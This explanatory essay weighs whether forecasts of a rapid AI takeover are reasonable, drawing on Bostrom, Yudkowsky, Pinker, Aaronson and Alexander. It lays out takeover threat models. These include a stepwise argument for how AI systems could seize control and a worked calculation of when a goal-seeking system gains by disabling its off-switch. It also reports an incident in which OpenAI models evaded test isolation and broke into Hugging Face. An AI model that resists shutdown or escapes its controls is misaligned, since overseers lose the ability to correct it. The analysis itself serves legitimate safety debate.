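# Is the forecast of a rapid AI takeover a reasoning failure or a reasonable judgement?

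## What the forecast claims and what would make it unreasonable

A rapid AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, against human wishes, within months or a few years of reaching human-level ability. Proponents of the forecast, including researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems, give it a substantial probability. Sceptics think it is very improbable, or too ill-defined to be given a number. The two groups disagree about the technology and also accuse each other of reasoning badly. Sceptics liken the forecast to magical thinking, religion or science fiction, and proponents reply that the sceptics are in denial. Whether either accusation is fair depends on what the forecast claims and what counts as bad reasoning.

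### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast makes four claims: that AI ability will rise very fast, that the resulting systems will be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, that they will be able to take control, and that they will do so before people can respond. All four have to hold, so a sceptic needs to reject only one, and different sceptics reject different ones.

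The claim about speed usually rests on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. The loop is expected to produce superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it is the takeoff, which is fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years or decades. The forecast does not require a fast takeoff, since one lasting two years could still end in a rapid takeover. It also does not require AI to beat people at everything. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that to become very dangerous AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The psychologist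 Steven Pinker doubts the picture of intelligence behind these claims. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* sets out to rebut a summary of Pinker's view, which holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Other sceptics accept that AI may advance rapidly but doubt that it will be misaligned. Someone with this view can expect superintelligence next year without worrying about a takeover. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI could not want to kill anyone unless it had wants, which he doubted it had. He now describes himself as far too uncertain to press any position.

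Even a system with the wrong aims might not seek control. The usual reason to expect that it would is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the argument that an agent maximising some quantity has a use for anything that gives it leverage, potentially every resource, and so comes into conflict with everyone else who needs resources. It also notes exceptions for agents whose aims are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future.

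An AI system could also want control without being able to take it. Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligent AI could design a virus that kills everyone, because people lack the biological data that such a design would require. The newsletter Noahpinion reports this view but rejects it, arguing that experts mistake what is hard for humans for what is hard in general. This dispute is about extinction, which could happen without an AI takeover. In the newsletter's own scenario, a nihilistic teenager uses AI to design the virus and orders it from a laboratory, so everyone may die without any AI system having taken control. AI systems might also take lasting control without causing human extinction.

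Even people who work on defence disagree about the last claim, that people respond too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked specialists about this and similar cases. Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits called them security incidents and thought better security practice was a more attainable place to start, though he would not predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less comfortable because she thought 10,000 smart, motivated agents working together would at some point find a way.

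The most pessimistic proponents also leave this claim open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. But *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to its position, lists among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. Because the forecast is conditional, a reader could accept it fully and still think a takeover unlikely overall, because she expects governments to stop the work in time.

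### The idea from 1965 to 2026

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the claim about speed in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso already contains the worry about misalignment. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, added rivalry to the argument in 1993. As *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts, he argued that the prize was so large that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. If he was right, a timely response is less likely.

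In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI, debated the matter on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single system could start small, improve its own design and very quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence might make the world economy double within weeks or months, but he expected many firms and systems to share in that growth by trading and copying improvements, so that no single one pulled far ahead. Both thought that change far faster than any in history was possible, but they disagreed about whether it would give one system control.

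Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, combined takeoff, instrumental convergence and the possibility of a decisive lead into one argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Fisher and Severini credit with a huge influence on elite opinion. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for a general audience. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book makes the basic case, describes how disaster might happen, though only as an example, and discusses what people should do.

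The alarm reached a mass audience a year later. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems' aims match what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

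Both men were talking about future AI systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, and said he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon telling CNN that current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction. In November, Coxon told the news agency AFP that self-improvement could compress decades of AI research into months, and that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027 if people do not understand the AI. The interview appears in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

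Little in the warning was new. More senior people had said much the same on at least four occasions since 2023, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and surveys had long shown that many AI researchers give extinction a probability of several per cent. The reactions again split along the four claims. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, disagreed with Coxon about timing but found his account of the two companies plausible and disconcerting, in a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

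Christiano's statement comes closer to describing a rapid takeover than Hubinger's does. Hubinger gave a lower bound on the probability that everyone dies within ten years, which excludes a takeover that people survive and could include a plague that humans release with AI's help. Such numbers are called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control. They mean little until the speaker states the outcome and the date.

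### Being right and being reasonable

Whether a forecast was reasonable depends on the evidence the forecaster had at the time and how she used it, not on whether it came true. Well-made forecasts of 10% fail to come true nine times in ten. So if Hubinger's figure was not far above 10%, he would have expected humanity to be alive and in charge of its affairs in September 2036, and that outcome would not show that his forecast was unreasonable.

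Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but concedes that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". An old failed forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but it does not affect what AI systems will do.

High stakes can confuse the question further, because they are a good reason to work on an improbable danger but don't make it more probable. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety while unsure how worried he ought to be. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

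A critic who calls the forecast a reasoning failure has to find a fault in the reasoning, such as a conclusion that does not follow even if the premises are true. "AI will be cleverer than people, therefore it will be able to do anything" is invalid in this way, and to accuse proponents of magical thinking is to claim that they rely on a similar argument. The opposing argument, "AI has never escaped control for good, therefore it never will", is also invalid.

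Bias is a fault in the forecast if someone demonstrates it, but naming a motive is not enough to do so. People on every side have motives. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has traced his worry to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen suspects that some of the worried want regulation to keep out their competitors. Gowers, in contrast, admits that he put off reading about the risk because he feared the moral duties he would have if he became convinced. Each of these explanations may be accurate, but a critic would still have to show that the motive made the belief depart from what the evidence supports.

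A judgement can also be unreasonable because it ignores evidence. Gowers describes the debate as having layers, starting with the objections that occur to any newcomer, followed by the standard rejoinders and then the answers to those. A sceptic who stops at the first layer has skipped arguments that a quick search would turn up. Expert testimony is evidence too, and both camps set some of it aside. Noahpinion urges readers not to listen to the doubting biologists. Marcus, as reported by Talking Points Memo, complains that most of the alarmed insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. Discounting an expert is legitimate if there is a good reason. Noahpinion points out that researchers failed for decades to make machines handle natural language, until language models did it. This shows that experts can misjudge difficulty, but it doesn't address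 the biologists' specific point about missing data.

The last way the forecast could be unreasonable is by being more confident than the evidence supports. Fisher and Severini divide those who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, who think the change is inevitable, and a weak camp, who think it is likely. They place Bostrom in the weak camp because he made the outcome depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain. Evidence can show that a change is likely without coming close to showing that it is inevitable. The columnist at Talking Points Memo goes further and says that nobody has any basis for putting probabilities on AI-caused extinction. If that were right, a sceptic would have no more basis for confidently saying "practically zero" than Hubinger has for saying 10%.

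### Calibration and Bayes' rule

Overconfidence can be measured, at least in part, by checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of them. If it rains on 60, she was too confident that it would stay dry. One wet day shows almost nothing about her calibration. Takeover forecasts are hard to check for the same reason, because a takeover would happen at most once, and it might leave nobody to check them. Observers can instead check a forecaster's record on other questions, but skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to an event without precedent.

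Calibration concerns a whole series of forecasts. For a single belief and a single piece of evidence the relevant tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. (A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19.) For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

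Suppose a buyer is worried about dry rot in an old house, and 5 in 100 houses of this type have it, so the odds start at 1 to 19. She notices a musty smell, which 80% of houses with dry rot have, as do 20% of sound houses. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. In 100 such houses, 4 with rot and 19 without it would smell musty, and 4 out of 23 is also about 17%. The smell more than triples the probability of rot, but the house is still probably sound. The buyer would be wrong to conclude that the house has rot, and also wrong to ignore the smell because most musty houses are sound.

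A second buyer starts from even odds because he knows that the cellar flooded last year. The same smell, with the same likelihood ratio, raises his odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The two buyers agree on how much the smell should change the odds, and both calculate correctly, yet they reach very different probabilities. If one of them is unreasonable, the fault is in his starting odds.

People who disagree about AI can differ over the prior odds or the likelihood ratio. With the break-in at Hugging Face, they differ over the likelihood ratio. Hall writes that Coxon and Hubinger see the recent incidents as early tremors of a possible catastrophe, which implies that such incidents are much more likely in a world heading for a takeover than in one that is not. If they are ordinary security failures that would occur about equally often in both worlds, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly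 change.

The rule also shows that the passing of time alone will settle little. If a proponent puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, their probabilities of survival are 90% and 99.9%, a ratio of about 0.9. An observer who initially gave the two views equal credence would still give the proponent's view about 47% after ten years without a catastrophe. Evidence about the separate claims can move the odds further, because speed, misalignment and the ability to take control would each leave signs that people could observe before any takeover.

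## Conceptual arguments: is intelligence being treated as magic?

Several prominent sceptics doubt that the word "superintelligence" refers to something that could exist. They think proponents treat intelligence as a magic power, so that predicting what a superintelligence would do is like predicting what a wizard would do. If they are right, evidence can't change the odds of a takeover.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, listed magical thinking among the common errors about AI in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He imagined showing a smartphone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not have explained how it worked, so he could not have known its limits. He might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold, and might never have guessed that it needed charging. Brooks thought people who talk about far-off AI are in Newton's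 position. They don't know how the machine would work, so they can credit it with any ability they like, and nobody can prove them wrong.

Pinker argued the point at more length in a June 2022 essay for the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year on AI safety at OpenAI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains the essay, Aaronson's reply and Pinker's answer. Pinker wanted to define intelligence "in terms of mechanism rather than magic", and suggested that it is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On this definition, the same basketball tactic is clever if a player wants to win and stupid if he wants to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, because no system can know everything about the world and someone has to build in its goals. He expected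 "better and better gadgets" but no omnipotent superintelligence.

Pinker put it more bluntly in emails of March 2023 to the political writer Richard Hanania, who had just published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania printed the exchange in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Pinker wrote that proponents treat intelligence as "a kind of magical pixie dust", enough of which would make a system all-knowing and all-powerful. He argued that intelligence is a gadget that computes particular outputs, which are useful in particular worlds. Hanania had also sent him an old essay by Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, and Pinker called it "spot on".

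Hanania also wondered in those emails whether intelligence might need living tissue. Pinker answered that the brain performs no miracles and that silicon could in principle carry out the same computations, though copying 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses might be impractical. This concession narrows the charge, because a machine with human abilities is not magic by his own standard. The dispute is about machines far beyond that level and what they could do.

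Pinker also complained in the emails that proponents start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until their reasoning departs from experience. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted that passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* and called his own view "not far from" Pinker's. A long chain of doubtful steps is a weakness, but it differs from magical thinking because every step could describe an ordinary mechanism.

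In 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to debate AI's danger to humanity, with $5,000 staked against $1,000, according to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker declined to join a "spectator sport" and published an open letter in the magazine Quillette instead. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the letter on 28 September, and IT之家 summarised that coverage in Chinese in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. According to the summary, Pinker still held that stories of doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, but he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He wants to address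 them through careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

Alexander, who in June had put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 20%, answered with an open letter of his own. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable and said he would address the arguments before the insults. Other sceptics still argued that intelligence was being treated as magic, but also worried about the industry. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, wrote an essay titled *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

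The charge that intelligence is being treated as magic combines three doubts: whether intelligence comes in amounts, whether more of it would bring power, and whether a powerful system would have any reason to seek control.

### Can one scale rank minds?

Takeover arguments often use a single scale of intelligence that runs from mice through chimpanzees and people to superintelligence. If there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments, no such scale exists and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

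The no-free-lunch theorems are compatible with one mind outperforming another on nearly every problem that either will meet. Nick Nolan cited the theorems in Pinker's favour in a comment on Aaronson's blog. David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved them in the 1990s, showed that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, so a method that beats random guessing on some problems must lose to it on others. But this average gives every possible problem the same weight, and almost all of those problems are noise with no pattern to find. The actual world has causes, effects and regularities, as Pinker's own definition of intelligence assumes, and one mind can outperform another by exploiting them better.

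Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence. Somebody had come close. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, discussed the question at length in his doctoral thesis of 2008, as Aaronson pointed out, and with Marcus Hutter he had proposed this measure of the intelligence of a system π:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

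Here μ is an environment that rewards some outcomes, and V is the total reward the system can expect to earn there. K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra digit halves the environment's weight. The sum is a weighted total of how well the system does across all environments, with simple ones counting most. Legg and Hutter built this single number from the same materials Pinker used, goals and environments. But nobody can calculate K in general, and someone who chose other weights could rank the same systems differently. Anyone willing to choose weights can therefore place minds on a single scale, just as a magazine can give every car one overall score.

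Pinker himself used the comparison with cars when the debate turned to human intelligence tests. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists summarise that tendency in a statistical factor called g, which Pinker has long defended. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, asked why one could not extrapolate g some way beyond the cleverest human. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which Aaronson published in July 2022, includes Pinker's answer. He said that g describes differences among people, within the narrow range that people occupy. A car with a stronger engine will often have a better sound system too, but an overall rating of cars does not explain how engines work, and nobody designs a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. Nor do abilities go together in machines the way they do in people. Since the 1970s, a few lines of code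 have been able to recall strings of digits far better than any person can, but that did not bring such programs any closer to driving a car.

That example shows that a correlation found in people may not hold in machines, but a similar correlation may still hold among the machines that companies now build. As evidence that it does, Alexander cites a study by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto that compared many language models on tests ranging from grammar and trivia to programming. He reports that a single factor explained about 80% of the variance in the models' scores.

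Pinker had remarked that one can always extract a principal component, the type of factor in question, from a set of correlated scores. That is true, but the component need not explain much. Suppose there are n tests and every pair of them has the same correlation r. The share of the total variance that the first component explains is then

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

With ten unrelated tests r is zero, and the share is 10%. For the share to reach 80%, the correlation has to be about 0.78, which is very high. So the models that did well on one kind of test mostly did well on the others. (The share is a figure for the whole set of tests. Alexander writes as though it applied to any one benchmark, and a particular benchmark could fit the factor much worse.)

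What the figure means for the future depends on why the scores rise together. Developers train most language models in similar ways on similar text, and a company that spends more on computing power tends to improve everything at once, just as a manufacturer of expensive cars fits better engines and better speakers. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go, so whether abilities arrive together depends partly on how people choose to build the system. This matters for a takeover because, if abilities do arrive together, a company that wants an excellent programmer also gets an excellent hacker. Alexander reports that they did arrive together, and that models became better at translation, sonnets and political forecasting, often without anyone training for those skills in particular. He adds that researchers have found g-like factors in rats and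 other animals, and that the number of neurons may account for much of the difference between species.

Alexander borrows his other argument from a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It argues that size is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but not tall, and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that words such as "big" and "intelligent" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

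The parody refutes the inference from "intelligence has many dimensions" to "no machine could be more intelligent than us". It doesn't show that future AI will exceed people on every dimension that matters, as a cruise ship does. Alexander admits that present systems are better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expects continued progress to lift even their weakest abilities past the human level. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling reason why it should do so just short of that level. Aaronson gave a biological reason for thinking the same. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and limited energy constrained the human brain, and it did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. These are good grounds for doubting that human intelligence is the upper limit, but they don't establish how soon a machine might pass it, or by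 how much.

Even a reliable ranking of systems by intelligence would not answer one of Pinker's objections. Aaronson had compared reactions to AI with reactions to Covid in early 2020, when people who dismissed an exponential curve as absurd changed their minds within weeks. Pinker thought the analogy encouraged muddled thinking. Health officials can count infected people, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so its "exponential growth" is undefined until somebody specifies what is growing. A ranking doesn't by itself give meaning to "a thousand times more intelligent". Aaronson built his own case for superintelligence on speed partly because "a thousand times faster" has a meaning.

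### From intelligence to power

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead: an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Einstein needed about one year for special relativity and ten more for general relativity, so the AI, given the physics of 1904, would find the first in roughly nine hours and the second about four days later. If the brain works by computation, as Pinker believes, such a machine is possible in principle. 4gravitons, a theoretical physicist, noted in *Einstein Years* (2022) that the example has the advantage of being easy for everyone to imagine, even though simulating Einstein might be an inefficient way to build an AI.

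Pinker replied that Einstein often fell short of the brilliance he is known for. He was less successful with quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. A machine that delivered such advice in seconds would not deserve to be called superintelligent. Pinker added that Einstein succeeded because he looked in the right places, and that speed hardly helps with a search that grows exponentially. If theories are written as strings of zeros and ones, each added digit doubles the number of possible theories, so a searcher who works a thousand times faster can cover strings only about ten digits longer.

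Aaronson thought that Pinker had changed the example. Aaronson had imagined a sped-up copy of Einstein, which would already be as good as Einstein at finding the right places to look. He is right on this point, because Pinker's objection applies to blind search, and Einstein did not search blindly.

Pinker's next objection was stronger. He argued that theories need data, which takes time to collect however fast scientists think. Scientists would still have to build accelerators and run clinical trials, so speeding up the scientists a thousandfold, he wrote, would not speed up science a thousandfold. Aaronson had allowed for some of this, since his machine would wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" while human physicists carried out the experiments it proposed.

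The size of the effect depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose that a share w of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, and that a machine does all the rest a thousand times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w+\dfrac{1-w}{1000}}$$

If experiments take up half of a project's time, the project goes only about twice as fast. If they take up a tenth, it goes about 10 times as fast, and if they take up a hundredth, about 91 times. Pinker's conclusion holds in every case, since all of these speedups are far below a thousandfold. But a scientific field that advanced ten times faster would make a decade's progress in a year.

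General relativity shows how much the wait for data can vary. Astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to measure how the Sun bends starlight, and faster thinking would not have shortened that wait. But Einstein had his first great success with the theory in 1915, when he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded decades before. A faster thinker gains most where the data already exist or arrive quickly. Pinker's examples, which also include space probes and laboratory biology, are all slow, whereas someone who writes and tests software gets an answer in seconds. His objection is therefore strong against a story in which an AI invents new physics or biology overnight, but much weaker against one in which it breaks into computers.

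Knowledge also does not guarantee power. Very clever people seldom rule the world, and Einstein could not bring about the world government he recommended. Peter Gerdes, another commenter on Aaronson's second post, suspected that Pinker's real point was that a superintelligence might amount to "a really really smart guy", who would be unlikely to orchestrate mass movements or take over the world.

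The usual answer is that AI would not resemble one clever person. Aaronson asked his readers to add simulations of John von Neumann and Jane Austen to the simulated Einstein, each a thousand times faster than the original and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought that such a population would quickly become the predominant intellectual force on earth, but that its ability to manipulate the physical world would remain limited. AI is therefore better compared to a very large organisation whose staff work without rest and share what they learn than to a lone genius. Organisations do overpower one another, but they need money, equipment and people who cooperate with them, and their rivals can notice the threat in advance.

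One can set out the argument from intelligence to power so that it requires nothing magical:

1. Taking control consists of many tasks, such as getting money and computers, persuading or paying people, and defeating those who resist.
2. The AI systems can do enough of these tasks better or faster than their opponents can.
3. They have access to the means they need, such as networks, accounts and willing helpers, and they have enough time.
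4. Therefore they can take control.

This version does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, because it mentions only the abilities that the tasks require. It also does not assume omniscience, since an AI that makes many mistakes can still beat opponents who make more. The argument depends mostly on the premise about means and time. Without it, a writer has gone straight from cleverness to unlimited power, and the word "magic" fairly applies. Including the premise requires the writer to say which networks, which helpers and how many months are involved, so that a sceptic can dispute the details.

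### Why would a system seek control?

Pinker sees no reason why an AI would want to take control, even if it could. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He argues that natural selection gave people goals such as power and status, while an AI has no such history and has whatever goals its makers build in. In his emails to Hanania he asked why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone, unless a James Bond villain had designed it to.

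Proponents agree with much of this. Pinker, citing the philosopher David Hume, wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent. Bostrom defends a nearly identical claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker infers that a superintelligent machine would not want to dominate people unless somebody gave it that wish, while Bostrom infers that it would not care about people unless somebody managed to give it that concern. Both inferences are sound, so intelligence alone does not make a machine hostile or kind.

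What separates them is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later gave it its name. As an argument it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system chooses actions according to how much they help it to reach some goal.
2. For most goals, the system is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
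3. People are able to switch the system off, change its goal or withhold resources.
4. The system understands all this and has a workable way of removing that ability.
5. Nothing else in its goals counts strongly enough against doing so.
6. Therefore the system has a reason to take control away from people.

The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Jesse Singal mentions it in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* to explain why proponents say that an AI could kill everyone without malice. Similarly, a company that drains a marsh can kill the frogs there without hating them.

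A small calculation shows what the argument does and does not require. Suppose that a system will reach its goal with probability p if it keeps running and with a lower probability q if people shut it down. If it behaves itself, they will shut it down anyway with probability s. It could instead try to disable the switch. The attempt succeeds with probability k, and if it fails, people certainly shut the system down. Its chance of reaching the goal is

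$$(1-s)\,p+s\,q \ \text{ if it complies,}\qquad k\,p+(1-k)\,q \ \text{ if it resists.}$$

Resistance is better exactly when k is greater than 1 − s, that is, when the chance of winning exceeds the chance of being left alone. If people would shut down a well-behaved system one time in ten, resistance is better only for a system with a more than 90% chance of winning, so a weak system with this goal should cooperate.

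The result changes if control also brings resources useful for the goal. Let p be 30% under human supervision and 90% once the system controls everything, and let q be zero. Compliance then gives a 27% chance of reaching the goal (90% of 30%), and resistance gives 90% of k, so the system does better by resisting whenever k is above 30%. For a goal that extra resources barely help, the threshold stays near 90%. The dangerous goals are therefore open-ended ones that more resources keep helping, which fits the exceptions AI Impacts made for systems with modest or short-term aims.

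The calculation includes no desire to dominate. To that extent Pinker's objection misses the argument, and readers have told him so. An admirer of his books, commenting under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) on the forum LessWrong, was sad that he had debated the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. The commenter wondered whether Pinker had never read about it, then recalled that the AI researcher Stuart Russell had outlined it to him in a podcast debate. In 2026, according to IT之家, Pinker still said that the paperclip story rests on confusing intelligence with a wish to dominate.

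His better objection concerns the goal itself. He wrote in 2022 that the standard story gives a future AI some "preposterously generic single goal", such as curing cancer, and that theorists then worry about the collateral damage. He argues that real systems have to balance several goals, and he includes this balancing in his definition of intelligence. For example, an engineer who asked for a cure for cancer would also want the patients to survive. This objection challenges the fifth premise, that nothing else in the system's goals counts strongly against taking control.

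Having several goals would not by itself make an AI system safe, because resources are useful for most combinations of goals too. People would be protected if the system gave enough weight to human wishes, or to staying under human control. Arguments about the nature of intelligence cannot settle whether developers can reliably produce such a system, which is the question of misalignment. Pinker treats safety as a normal part of engineering, like the measures that prevent fires and drownings. Proponents reply that engineers write down the specification of a bridge, whereas developers train an AI system on examples and cannot inspect it to find out which goal it has acquired.

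Pinker can also question whether AI systems choose their actions as the first premise describes. He described GPT-3, the language model of the day, as a program for extrapolating text, and Boudry and Gowers doubted that an AI wants anything. The argument doesn't require an AI to want things in the sense of having feelings. A chess program protects its king without feeling anything. But it does so only within the game, and it never tries to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer. The argument requires systems that pursue goals in the wider world over long periods and take their own operators into account. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the premise is less speculative than it was in 2022, though experiments are needed to determine how far it holds for any given system.

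Instrumental convergence is a valid argument that a system with certain goals would have one reason to take control, but the calculation shows how easily other considerations outweigh that reason. Firms nearly always want more money, yet few try to overthrow a government, because they would probably lose and trading is cheaper. The claim that any superintelligence would inevitably seize power omits the conditions about goals and the chances of success.

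### Forecasts that need magic and forecasts that do not

Pinker's description of his opponents fits some forecasts much better than others. In the open letter, he wrote that their idea of superintelligence consists of "perfect omniscience". Alexander answered that his case requires only that each generation of models be more intelligent than the last, until at some point they surpass people. But forecasters who expect an AI to work out all of biology by pure thought, or to go from its first clever idea to control of the world in an afternoon, do assume omniscience or something close to it, and they ignore the experiments, materials and time required. The same is true of anyone who answers every practical difficulty by saying that a superintelligence would find a way.

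The version that Yudkowsky defended against Hanson in 2008 is harder to classify. It is not magical in Pinker's sense, because self-improvement is a mechanism. But its speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and on how long the system must wait for computers and test results. A forecaster who assumes that the process will run away, without estimating these, is still treating intelligence as magic.

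The charge that intelligence is being treated as magic fails against a forecast in which every step is something people already do. In this forecast, many copies of a system, each better than people at programming, planning and persuasion, spend a year or two acquiring money, computers and human helpers before anyone stops them. Pinker himself now worries about cyberattacks and unconstrained agents. How likely these are to lead to a takeover depends on how capable the agents become, how many run at once and how well people guard against them. A sceptic may still think the forecast very unlikely, but must base that argument on these factors.

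The skeptic also has to estimate how long her obstacles would delay a takeover. Pinker wrote that the time scale of discovery "will still be capped by empirical reality", which is surely true, but the cap could be six months or sixty years. Because experiments take time, a takeover can't happen in an afternoon, but that alone is no evidence against one that takes two years.

Showing that superintelligence is possible helps proponents less than they may think, because it could still be far off or never be built. In the July 2022 exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman, whom people can imagine but will never meet. Aaronson replied with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who found it absurd that a single device might play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums. That sceptic would have been wrong about the device but right that it was a very long way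 off. Pinker in turn recalled the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. No law of physics forbids them, but nobody has built one because the work would be extremely difficult and the benefit doubtful.

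## Psychological and historical evidence: faith, fear and denial

People who follow the same arguments about superintelligence can assign very different probabilities to a rapid AI takeover, and each side has explanations for the other's error. Sceptics suspect that proponents have found a substitute for religion, absorbed too much science fiction, or are helping to sell a product. Proponents suspect that sceptics are too afraid to acknowledge the danger or have salaries that depend on ignoring it. Sceptics also appeal to history, since every earlier prediction that technology was about to destroy civilisation has been wrong.

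### Faith, fiction and marketing

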